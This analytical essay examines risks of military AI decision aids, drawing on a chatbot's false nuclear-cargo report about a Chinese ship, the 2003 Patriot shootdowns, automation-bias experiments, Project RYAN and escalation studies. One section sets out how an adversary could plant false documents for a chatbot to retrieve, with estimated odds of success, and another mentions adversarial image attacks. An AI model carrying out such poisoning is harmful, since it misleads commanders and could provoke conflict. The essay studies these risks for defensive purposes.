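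Human analysts also lose information about sources when they summarise, but a commander can call the analyst and ask how sure they are and why. An analyst who let a chatbot do the reasoning may have no answer, and asking the chatbot again may produce a new explanation that has little to do with how it reached its original conclusion.

One remedy would be to keep the chatbot's original answer attached to the report, with a link from each claim to its source document. Readers could then see that the claim about nuclear components had only one source or none. This would have helped the officials who examined the report, and the first commander who read it might have found the problem.

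The other case in the senators' letter shows that people can also miss important information when systems are poorly connected. In late February an American missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, killing an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that an intelligence analyst's note had been missed and that the military's systems did not communicate, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. The senators cite reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data. Better connections between databases might have brought the note to the people choosing targets. But combining more data helps only if warnings and sources stay attached to it, since the chatbot in the ship case had both secret and public material and still got the answer wrong.

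### Pressure for speed and uneven rules

A suspect ship creates time pressure because it may soon reach a port where nobody can board it. At 15 knots, a typical speed for a cargo ship, it covers 360 nautical miles in a day. But the deadline is still hours away, so there is time to spend a few minutes rereading a manifest.

Older intelligence officials, including some who broadly support military AI, told CNN that the new AI tools had added to the pressure on analysts to produce and share intelligence faster, which made mistakes more likely. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," said one source, whose remark also appears in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. When drafting takes minutes, checking becomes the slowest part of the job, so it is an obvious place to save time.

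Officials who favour rapid adoption argue that the United States must decide at least as fast as China. This argument is strongest for an incoming missile, where a late answer is useless, and much weaker for a merchant ship that aircraft can follow while someone checks the facts.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to give the department's three million staff access to AI models, at every level of classification. Hindustan Times quotes his promise to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers. Several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the output. A commander who receives a report from another headquarters may therefore not know what checks it has passed. The three senators blame the administration for treating governance as an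 obstacle to adoption. They may be right, but the public evidence does not show that the analyst broke a rule or that a stricter one would have stopped the report.

One of CNN's sources said that hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since the tools spread. Outsiders have no count of the errors or of the reports written with AI, so they cannot tell whether the mistake about the ship was rare or was a common kind of error with an unusually dangerous subject.

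### What a planted falsehood would have had to pass

An adversary could have planted a false claim in the public material, for example with an invented cargo listing. People who expect eavesdroppers can also plant false claims in signals intelligence by saying them where they will be overheard. Once the claim was in the chatbot's answer, the attacker would have needed no further access. The analyst would have formatted and circulated it, and the commanders would have trusted it, as happened with the accidental error.

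The attack would have needed luck to get that far. An analyst had to ask about that particular ship, and the chatbot had to pick up the planted item and give it more weight than the rest of the evidence. The analyst then had to accept the answer, commanders had to think it worth acting on, and the claim had to pass the last check. If each of these five steps had an independent 50% chance of success, the attack would succeed about once in 32 attempts. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an attacker might plant stories about a hundred ships and hope that three would work. The attacker could not choose which three, and investigators might notice a pattern in a hundred similar stories, as happened with the phantom warships.

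The last check might also have worked less well against a planted falsehood. An official who returns to the sources finds nothing to support a claim that a chatbot made up, but does find a document that an adversary planted, and must then work out whether it is genuine. Learning that a chatbot wrote the report could even mislead officials, because they might blame the software and leave the planted document in the database for the next analyst.

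An attacker would have even less control over what happened after a successful attack. Defense One describes the aim of Chinese counter-AI warfare as making an enemy's AI "chase phantoms and miss the real threat". Suppose Iran had planted the claim to draw American aircraft away from its coast. The plan would have worked only if the Americans diverted the right aircraft at the right time. They might instead have ignored the claim or sent aircraft from somewhere else. They might have telephoned Beijing, exposed the forgery and tightened their checks, or boarded the ship and killed a Chinese sailor.

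The attacker chooses the false document but can't control how the chatbot's answer will present it, and chatbots can answer the same question differently on different occasions. A modest lie about missile parts might reach the commander as a claim about nuclear weapons. No one has data on how such attacks turn out, but an unintended outcome seems at least as likely as the intended one, because there are many possible results and the attacker has little control over them. That should worry China if it ever considers planting such a story about one of its own ships, since its crew would be aboard. A third party that would gain from any quarrel between the United States and China has much less reason to hold back.

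## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and experiments on trust in machine advice

Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship because they had time to reread the intelligence behind it. The crews of US Army Patriot air-defence batteries had far less time during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when their missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killed three aircrew. Both shootdowns began with a false warning from the system, which an integrity attack would also produce, though enemy tampering caused neither. In both cases people had the power to stop the missile.

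### What the Patriot crews saw

Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise the launch, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is much more to confuse with a missile. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, says the Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode, then came to trust it too much after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

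The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

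Several faults combined to produce the false warning. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, and the pilot and navigator received no warning of the failure. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had to contact headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

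The inquiry also listed training as a contributory factor. Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on spotting false alarms. US Central Command's investigation found that those who fired had acted in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

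Commanders then wanted a second check before each launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the reported missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

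Central Command described the error differently. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. On either account, several people could have questioned the warning, but none stopped the launch. If they were all looking at the same false track, their agreement added no evidence that it was a missile.

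An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley had a stake in the question, having warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It blamed two wider failings as well: the electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the different air-defence systems did not share what they detected.

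The crews had some reason to trust Patriot. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But in the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. About 60 batteries were monitoring them, which gave the system millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate would produce a few false alarms. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, two of them against friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was a mistake even though Patriot almost never misclassified an aircraft.

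Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can stay alert under those conditions, and thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how often people accept bad advice from a machine, which two accidents can't show. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice described as coming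 from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the chance of switching after advice from an AI was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 percent for people with some background, and fell to 16 percent for people with the most. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short course on a decision aid could leave officers more trusting of it than no course would.

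About half the advice was correct, though, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) counted the mistakes separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check it.

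When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. As a share of all trials, including those with correct advice, the rates were 3.9 and 9.0 percent. Even the cadets' rate of about one switch for every twelve wrong recommendations may be enough for an attacker who can corrupt many recommendations.

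The study does not explain what protected the cadets. They knew more about AI than the public did and were less convinced that it is more accurate than people, but neither background in AI nor skill in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice. The public sample dates from 2022, before chatbots were widespread, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison with the later cadet sample still holds because the task had not changed.

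The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust. In ordinary use it probably is, but an attack can corrupt a system after it has passed its tests. The label "extensively tested" would still be true, and officers would keep giving the advice extra weight.

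Three aspects of the experiment probably make people look more careful than they would be in a headquarters. A fielded aid would be right far more often than half the time, and a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is constantly accurate. The count of mistakes excluded the harder rounds, in which the feature needed to check the advice was completely hidden. A staff officer reading a summary of intercepts may be in the same position. The wrong answers were also random, whereas an enemy would choose the cases in which a false answer was most believable.

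Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, says the sample was nearly 100 officers and does not represent the US military. Each officer read nine invented descriptions of military AI used in a large war and rated their trust in it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with a moderate level, and full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared control. The greatest risk to civilians lowered trust by 0.31, and international regulation raised it by about 0.1.

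Lushenko takes the results as evidence against the idea that officers defer to machines uncritically, but the survey measured only what officers said they would trust. No one in it received a recommendation or had to decide whether it was wrong. The officers were also told how precise each system was, whereas a commander whose aid had been corrupted would be relying on a precision figure that was no longer accurate.

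### When people reject good advice

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to get permission. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came. An enemy who had deliberately caused the two accidents would have opened a gap in the coalition's defences without damaging a launcher.

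People also reject correct machine output during a crisis. When the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Researchers call the tendency to discard a machine's good advice "algorithm aversion". Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier work in which people trusted a system less after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable.

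In the West Point study of algorithm aversion, people probably rejected correct advice much less often than reported. Kahn and colleagues give rates of 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, but these figures seem to include people who already agreed with the advice. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and 44 percent of rounds, or about 519 in all, came with advice from an AI. Kahn and colleagues count 516 trials, so they can hardly have excluded the rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

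A civilian experiment gives firmer evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people check facts online with the help of an AI's predictions. They found that people gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement and less because they underrated the AI. A warning that an enemy had tampered with the aid would presumably make people give its advice even less weight. The participants had no such warning, so the size of this effect is a guess.

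An enemy could deliberately make a staff distrust its decision aid. After one proven case of tampering, the staff may ignore the aid for days while engineers search for more, and a false claim to have poisoned the model might have the same effect with almost no effort. An attack on the aid's answers then also becomes an attack on its availability, because the aid is running but nobody uses it.

### How much tampering an aid can suffer and still be worth following

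An invented example shows when an officer would do better without a decision aid. Suppose the aid is right 95 percent of the time, but only 50 percent of the time on decisions that an enemy has attacked. An officer working without it is right 80 percent of the time. The officer cannot tell which decisions are under attack, so must either always follow the aid or never use it.

If the enemy attacks 100 of 1,000 decisions, the aid gets 855 of the 900 ordinary ones right and 50 of the 100 attacked ones, for a total of 905, compared with the officer's 800. If *q* is the share of decisions under attack, the aid is right 0.95 − 0.45*q* of the time, which equals the officer's 0.80 when *q* is one third. Below that share, an officer who knows that the enemy has corrupted the aid should still follow it.

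The result changes if the enemy picks the decisions that matter most. Suppose each attacked decision counts ten times as much as an ordinary one. The aid still gains 0.15 correct answers on each ordinary decision, but on each attacked one it loses 0.30, which counts as 3. Following the aid is better than deciding alone only while 0.15 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 3*q*, which holds until about 5 percent of decisions are under attack. At 10 percent, the officer would do better alone, even though following the aid would still produce more correct answers.

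The threshold also depends on how effective the attack is. An aid that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than chance, but an enemy with full control could make it wrong every time. If all decisions are equally important, following the aid would then stop being worthwhile at about 16 percent instead of a third.

Hawley warns that people who mostly watch a machine lose the ability to do its work. If the officer's unaided accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, always following the aid would remain the better choice until more than half of all decisions were under attack. A staff that has lost its skills has good reason to keep following a badly corrupted system, because its own judgement has become less reliable.

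No staff knows the true value of *q*. It may stay close to zero through years of peacetime use and then jump on the first day of a war, when the record of good advice is longest and most persuasive.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing officers how certain the aid is can help them catch accidental errors, because they can concentrate on the doubtful cases, but it could also help an attacker. Participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues put in less effort when the AI was confident. Agarwal and colleagues recommend letting the AI decide alone when it is confident and giving the uncertain cases to people, together with the AI's prediction. This is sensible for a system that nobody has attacked, but a corrupted model can be confident and wrong, and under this arrangement no one would review its worst errors.

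Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations of an aid's reasoning could also increase misplaced trust if they were simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who knew little about AI. The review found that the best designs make people engage with the output and verify it independently.

Training with deliberately wrong advice has some support, mostly indirect. The PLA newspaper proposed training of this kind, in wargames where officers practise overruling the machine. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from military training, but the study did not compare cadets who had practised on bad advice with cadets who had not. Experience after 2003 is more discouraging. The Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, yet Hawley reported in 2017 that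 similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Crews had learned to recognise the failures of 2003, but an enemy would try to cause a different kind of failure.

Hawley thinks the training was too short and the Army moved people on before they became expert. The Army's own board had criticised the earlier courses for teaching rote drills instead of critical thinking. Hawley would give crews difficult and varied cases over a long period, so that they learn from experience when to trust the system. This would cost more than adding a module to an existing course, but it would counter both misplaced trust and the loss of skill.

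Better evidence about real decisions supports independent second analysis. The British inquiry thought that a better understanding of the wider air picture would probably have made the Patriot crew more likely to identify the Tornado as friendly. That picture would have come from other sensors, so the battery's faulty criteria would not have affected it. The F/A-18 case suggests that a second person looking at the same screen gives much less protection.

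Suppose that, in the invented example, such a check is done by an analyst who is right 80 percent of the time and answers each yes-or-no question without seeing the aid's answer. The analyst and the aid would disagree on about 23 of 100 ordinary decisions, and the aid would be right in 19 of those. They would disagree on about 50 of 100 attacked decisions, and the aid would be wrong in 40 of those. The staff would have to resolve many false alarms, but the analyst would catch four-fifths of the aid's errors under attack. The staff could also infer from a sudden rise in disagreements that something had happened to the aid, though an attack on one important decision would cause no such rise. All these figures assume that the analyst and the aid do not share a poisoned source.

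A rule requiring a second look also has to match how the software works. The standby order of 2003 failed because an officer understood a command as "prepare," but in automatic mode the command caused the system to fire. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's main actions, and noted that this would require changes to the software, displays and training.

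Waiting to fire would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were about 3 percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, but those rounds hid more of the aircraft as well as allowing less time, so they don't show the effect of time alone. Waiting helps only if new information arrives or someone looks for it. The Patriot crew would have gained from simply watching the radar for longer, whereas an officer with a false intelligence report has to use the time to find its source. The risk of waiting also varies. If the Tornado had really been an anti-radiation missile, a crew that held its fire might have lost its radar and perhaps their lives.

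## Attacks on decision aids in a crisis: Project RYAN and recent exercises

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to judge a false warning. Soviet leaders in the early 1980s would have had no more than about ten minutes to decide how to answer a surprise nuclear attack, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). To get earlier warning, the Soviet security service, the KGB, started Project RYAN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It built a computer model of the balance of power and set up a worldwide watch for signs of an attack. No one has shown that an enemy tampered with the model or the reports. The Soviets distorted them themselves, but the project's history gives some idea of how a government might react to a decision aid that an enemy had corrupted.

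### A score for the balance of power

The Board is an independent panel that advises the US president on intelligence. For its review, members and staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government declassified the review in 2015. The Board reported that in the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without a computer. The resulting model held about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

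The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of the combined power of the United States. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 percent, though they preferred 70, and they considered 40 the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. According to one report in the review, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score dropping below 40. However, the Board found no sign that the model was part of Soviet war plans and could not establish how much it influenced the Politburo.

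Because the score is a ratio, overestimating American strength by 12.5 percent would have lowered it from 45 to the threshold of 40. Soviet planners made larger errors than that about individual weapons. Warsaw Pact sources credited the American Pershing II missile with a range of 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow from West Germany, when its real range was 1,800. Using the longer range, the Soviets calculated that Moscow would have about eight minutes' warning. It is unknown whether the wrong range was entered into the model.

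Even with accurate data, the model would probably have produced alarming results. Similar American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. Inferring an American attack from that vulnerability was less sound. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they read a measure of strength as a warning about intentions. The Board suspected that a single number especially appealed to the Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

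### Alarms that officers had to report

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its senior officers that the United States was preparing for war, and made warning of a nuclear attack their first priority. A new institute inside the KGB asked for more time to work out what to look for, but had to be ready to send its first intelligence requirements abroad by November. Some officers in the field thought the haste had produced badly conceived requests, such as those for reports on the president's airborne headquarters and on movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

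The list of RYAN indicators kept growing. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a catalogue of 292 indicators that the KGB shared with East Germany's security service, the Stasi. Many concerned activity around government buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot. Others, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would prepare for war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. The reports then alarmed headquarters, which demanded more.

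A long list of indicators produces alarms in peacetime too. In 1986 the Stasi said it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, at least to some degree. If each of those had a 5 percent chance of looking abnormal in any month for innocent reasons, officers would report about 11 warning signs a month even when no attack was being prepared. Analysts can allow for this if they know the normal number and which signs matter most. But Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that either service had weighted or ranked the indicators, or decided how many would point to an attack, although the balance-of-power model did have weights.

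Soviet intelligence officials knew that an enemy could exploit the system. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart that they had to avoid being deceived. Someone who knew the list of indicators could have triggered some of them with little effort, for instance by keeping the lights on and the car parks full at the right ministries. The Board did not investigate American deception programmes of the time, so it could not rule out that some alarming signs were deliberate, though it gave no evidence that they were.

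### Historians' doubts about the war scare

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO's headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The Board concluded that Soviet leaders genuinely feared an attack and that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger". American intelligence estimates in 1984 had dismissed such fears as propaganda. A 1997 study for the CIA also judged genuine fear closer to the truth. In March 1984 President Reagan asked whether the Soviets were afraid or putting on a show. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret government documents, the right answer was both.

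The historian Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disputes that the Able Archer exercise nearly led to war. By this account, RYAN was still a fledgling research project in November 1983 and could not have raised the alarm. The claim that it did comes mainly from Gordievsky's memory, and none of the documents he smuggled out links RYAN directly to the exercise. Russian memoirs of the period do not mention Able Archer and treat the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner that September, with 269 people aboard, as the most dangerous moment. Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny have also challenged the story of a near-disaster. Andropov told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

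East German files support Miles on the timing. The Stasi did not begin systematic collection for RYAN until 1985, and in a report dated 7 November 1983, the day Able Archer began, a senior KGB officer said there were still no central decisions on the project. Part of the disagreement may come from the name, which refers to both the computer model and the watch for indicators. According to the Board, the model had been running since the late 1970s, while the watch was still taking shape. There is strong evidence of Soviet fear but only weak evidence that RYAN brought the two sides close to war.

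### The Atlantic Council workshop

Researchers have recently studied how governments would behave if someone attacked their military AI. Kunertova led one such study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. It included background research, interviews and a closed workshop in Washington, where policy experts and academics discussed autonomous weapons and a decision-support system. Their remarks were not attributed, so they could speak freely. The study ended with a set of scenarios for the next decade.

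The experts thought an adversary would most likely blind sensors, spread misinformation that the software could not fit into a pattern, damage undersea cables or spy on suppliers' laboratories. They considered people the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms, and computing power the least vulnerable. Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf, shortly before the study appeared, give some reason to doubt that computing power is the least vulnerable part.

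Participants then ranked seven possible responses to an imagined attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. They tended to put diplomacy and electronic warfare first, often together, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations, and lasers and microwave weapons. They saw economic sanctions as a slower tool. They thought the least likely and most escalatory response was a nuclear weapon designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and agreed that NATO could not accept the use of such a weapon over its own territory. Kunertova concludes that the target, damage and casualties determine how far a conflict escalates, and that it matters little whether the attacker used AI.

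This conclusion is plausible for drones, whose damage everyone can see. It is less helpful for an attack on a decision aid, because the victim may not know what the damage is or even whether an attack has occurred. No one in the exercise had to decide whether their own information about the Baltic was false. The ranking also mixes how dangerous a response is with how useful it would be. Sanctions came late because they take time to work, not because they are more escalatory than an air strike.

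The scenarios differ in whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage and whether it makes their opponents feel more threatened. In "guarded opportunism", which Kunertova considers the most plausible, AI brings an advantage without adding to the fear, though sabotage and disinformation continue below the level of war. In "brave new world", AI brings both. Autonomous systems clash faster than people can intervene, and states turn to nuclear pulse weapons against AI. In "minority report", governments overestimate AI and race for advantages that do not exist, which makes everyone less secure. In "AI fatigue", which serves as a comparison, AI brings neither an advantage nor added fear.

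RYAN most resembles "minority report". The East Germans doubted that the Soviets could make the computers work, and Schaefer and colleagues found signs of software problems that were apparently never solved. Yet the project may have added to Soviet anxiety. An unreliable aid can therefore affect a crisis if leaders believe in it, as can a rival's aid that only seems to work.

### Credibility, trust and attribution

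Researchers have mostly studied how AI could upset relations between nuclear powers when it works well. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by its European branch for the British Foreign Office, examines what could happen when an adversary disrupts, denies or manipulates AI. It covers AI in the armed forces and in critical infrastructure, and considers the effects of interference on credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. It starts from the premise that these effects will grow as governments rely more on AI, and that proposals for international rules rarely address such interference.

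An attack on a decision aid can damage a government's credibility, because deterrence works only if an opponent believes that a threatened response will follow. If the government announces that someone has corrupted the software that plans its air operations, its allies can check their own copies, but its enemy learns that a response may be slow or badly aimed. If the government keeps quiet, it protects its reputation but leaves its allies exposed. They may trust its data less when they find out, and if the alliance stops sharing radar tracks, its members will know less about what is in the air, even if most of the tracks were sound.

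Attribution is harder still because, as Kunertova notes, sabotage can look like an accident. A wrong answer from a decision aid might come from a software fault, a rival preparing to attack, a rival that is only spying, or a third country that wants the two rivals to fight. The same access can serve both spying and sabotage, so even finding the intruder may not reveal its purpose.

The Board proposed a way to reason about such cases after criticising the American estimates of 1984, in which analysts had confidently committed to one explanation. It wanted analysts to give each plausible explanation two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. A staff might judge that a corrupted map has a 70 percent chance of resulting from a fault, a 25 percent chance of resulting from spying and a 5 percent chance of resulting from preparations for an attack. It would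 still have to take the last explanation seriously, because wrongly rejecting it could do the most harm.

However, the KGB reasoned in much the same way when it searched for an unlikely attack because missing one would have been fatal. The method is safe only if the staff also weighs the harm of acting on a false alarm, which in a nuclear crisis may be as great as the harm of missing a real attack.

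### How a misled opponent may react

An attacker can try to make an opponent feel too safe or too threatened. False calm may hide troop movements, and a false alarm may draw forces to the wrong place. However, the attacker cannot control how the opponent reacts. A false alarm meant to wear out an air-defence crew may persuade its government that war has begun. False calm lasts only until the opponent discovers the tampering, and the opponent will then ask what the attacker wanted to hide.

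*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts share this worry and warn that manipulation of military AI could lead to pre-emptive nuclear use. Because the systems are opaque, neither side can easily tell why the other's AI recommended an action or predict what it will do next, which makes a crisis less stable. The analysts also point out that conventional and nuclear forces may share command and communications systems, so an attack on these systems to win a conventional battle could look like an attempt to disable the opponent's nuclear forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) likewise argues that military AI can influence nuclear escalation even when it is not part of a nuclear weapon system.

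Blinding an opponent is especially dangerous because it can make striking first seem the better choice. Suppose a government expects a loss of 100 if it waits and suffers a first strike, 80 if it strikes first, and nothing if it waits and no attack comes. Waiting then has an expected loss of 100 times the probability of an attack, so striking first seems better only when that probability is above 80 percent. If an attack on its warning system would leave its forces exposed, raising the loss from waiting and being hit to 160, the threshold drops to 50 percent. The attack on the warning system also makes a first strike seem more likely, because a country preparing one would want to blind its opponent. Governments consider more than these few numbers, but Soviet doctrine did favour pre-empting an attack that seemed imminent.

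Kunertova, however, cites research in which cyberattacks restrained escalation and even calmed crises, as well as wargames in which attacks on large drones were less likely to escalate than attacks on crewed aircraft. A government can tolerate losing a drone because it knows what it has lost, but after an attack on a warning system it may not know which of its other systems still work. Kunertova acknowledges that the effects of cyberattacks are hard to assess and attribute during an attack, and that this makes miscalculation more likely.

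### Whether distrust calms a crisis

An attack on a decision aid would arguably make war less likely. Leaders who no longer trusted the aid would check its output by other means, which would give diplomats time to talk. SIPRI warns that opaque recommendations from AI can bias a decision-maker towards acting, so ignoring them would remove some of the pressure to act. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship ended when officials re-examined the intelligence. During Able Archer 83, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw Warsaw Pact forces go on alert and advised against raising the American alert to match. The Board thought this was the right decision but noted that the officers involved had acted on instinct, without guidance.

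Whether distrust of a decision aid calms leaders depends on what the aid was reporting. Suppose leaders think there is a 5 percent chance of an attack, and a report from an aid they trust shifts the odds twentyfold in either direction. A warning raises their estimate to 51 percent, and an all-clear lowers it to about 0.3 percent. If they then learn that the aid is unreliable and ignore it, their estimate returns to 5 percent. This calms leaders who had received a warning but alarms those who had received an all-clear.

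If an enemy is five times as likely to tamper with the aid when preparing an attack as at other times, leaders who find evidence of tampering and ignore the aid's report should raise their estimate of the chance of attack to 21 percent. That is lower than the 51 percent they would reach after a trusted warning, but about 80 times the figure after a trusted all-clear. An attacker who wants a calmer opponent would therefore be unwise to damage an aid that already shows no threat.

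Distrust also does not slow a decision if leaders expect to lose their forces by waiting. The Soviet Union responded to doubts about warning time by preparing to act faster. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. By some point between 1982 and 1985, they could launch within 20 minutes. In August 1981, Moscow also had its Warsaw Pact allies sign an agreement that let it send their forces to war without consulting them first, partly because it feared there would be no time. Both changes made a false warning more dangerous, although they reduced the danger from a late one.

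NATO could be tempted to do something similar. Kunertova recommends that the alliance agree on what would trigger a response and delegate authority in advance for situations where time is short, to avoid both escalation and paralysis. Agreeing in advance could help because allies would not have to argue about thresholds while under attack. Delegation is riskier if the decision aid itself is under attack. A local commander with authority to respond may see the same corrupted picture as headquarters, with fewer other sources to compare it with and fewer people to raise doubts. The proposal would be safer if commanders had to confirm the danger through a source that did not feed the aid.

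Many senior KGB specialists on the United States had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views, and Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, thought Project RYAN a burdensome waste of time. They carried out their orders anyway. The reports sent to the leadership left out these doubts, so they could not inform its decisions.

### A new kind of risk or a familiar one

Kunertova holds that attacks on military AI carry familiar cyber risks, such as stolen secrets, altered data and cut cables, but have larger consequences when a headquarters depends on software to see, decide and act. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* agrees that some of the methods are not unique to AI. The Jeep trial by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the newer methods are harder to use in the field.

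The philosopher David Danks argues the opposite in IEEE Spectrum. Researchers have made an image classifier mistake a turtle for a rifle by using small changes that people barely notice, an error that no ordinary deception would cause an intelligence officer to make. A person looking at the picture would correct the mistake at once. The danger is greatest in surveillance, where there is far too much data for people to review. AI may filter the data with nobody checking, then pass the result to those who make decisions about nuclear weapons.

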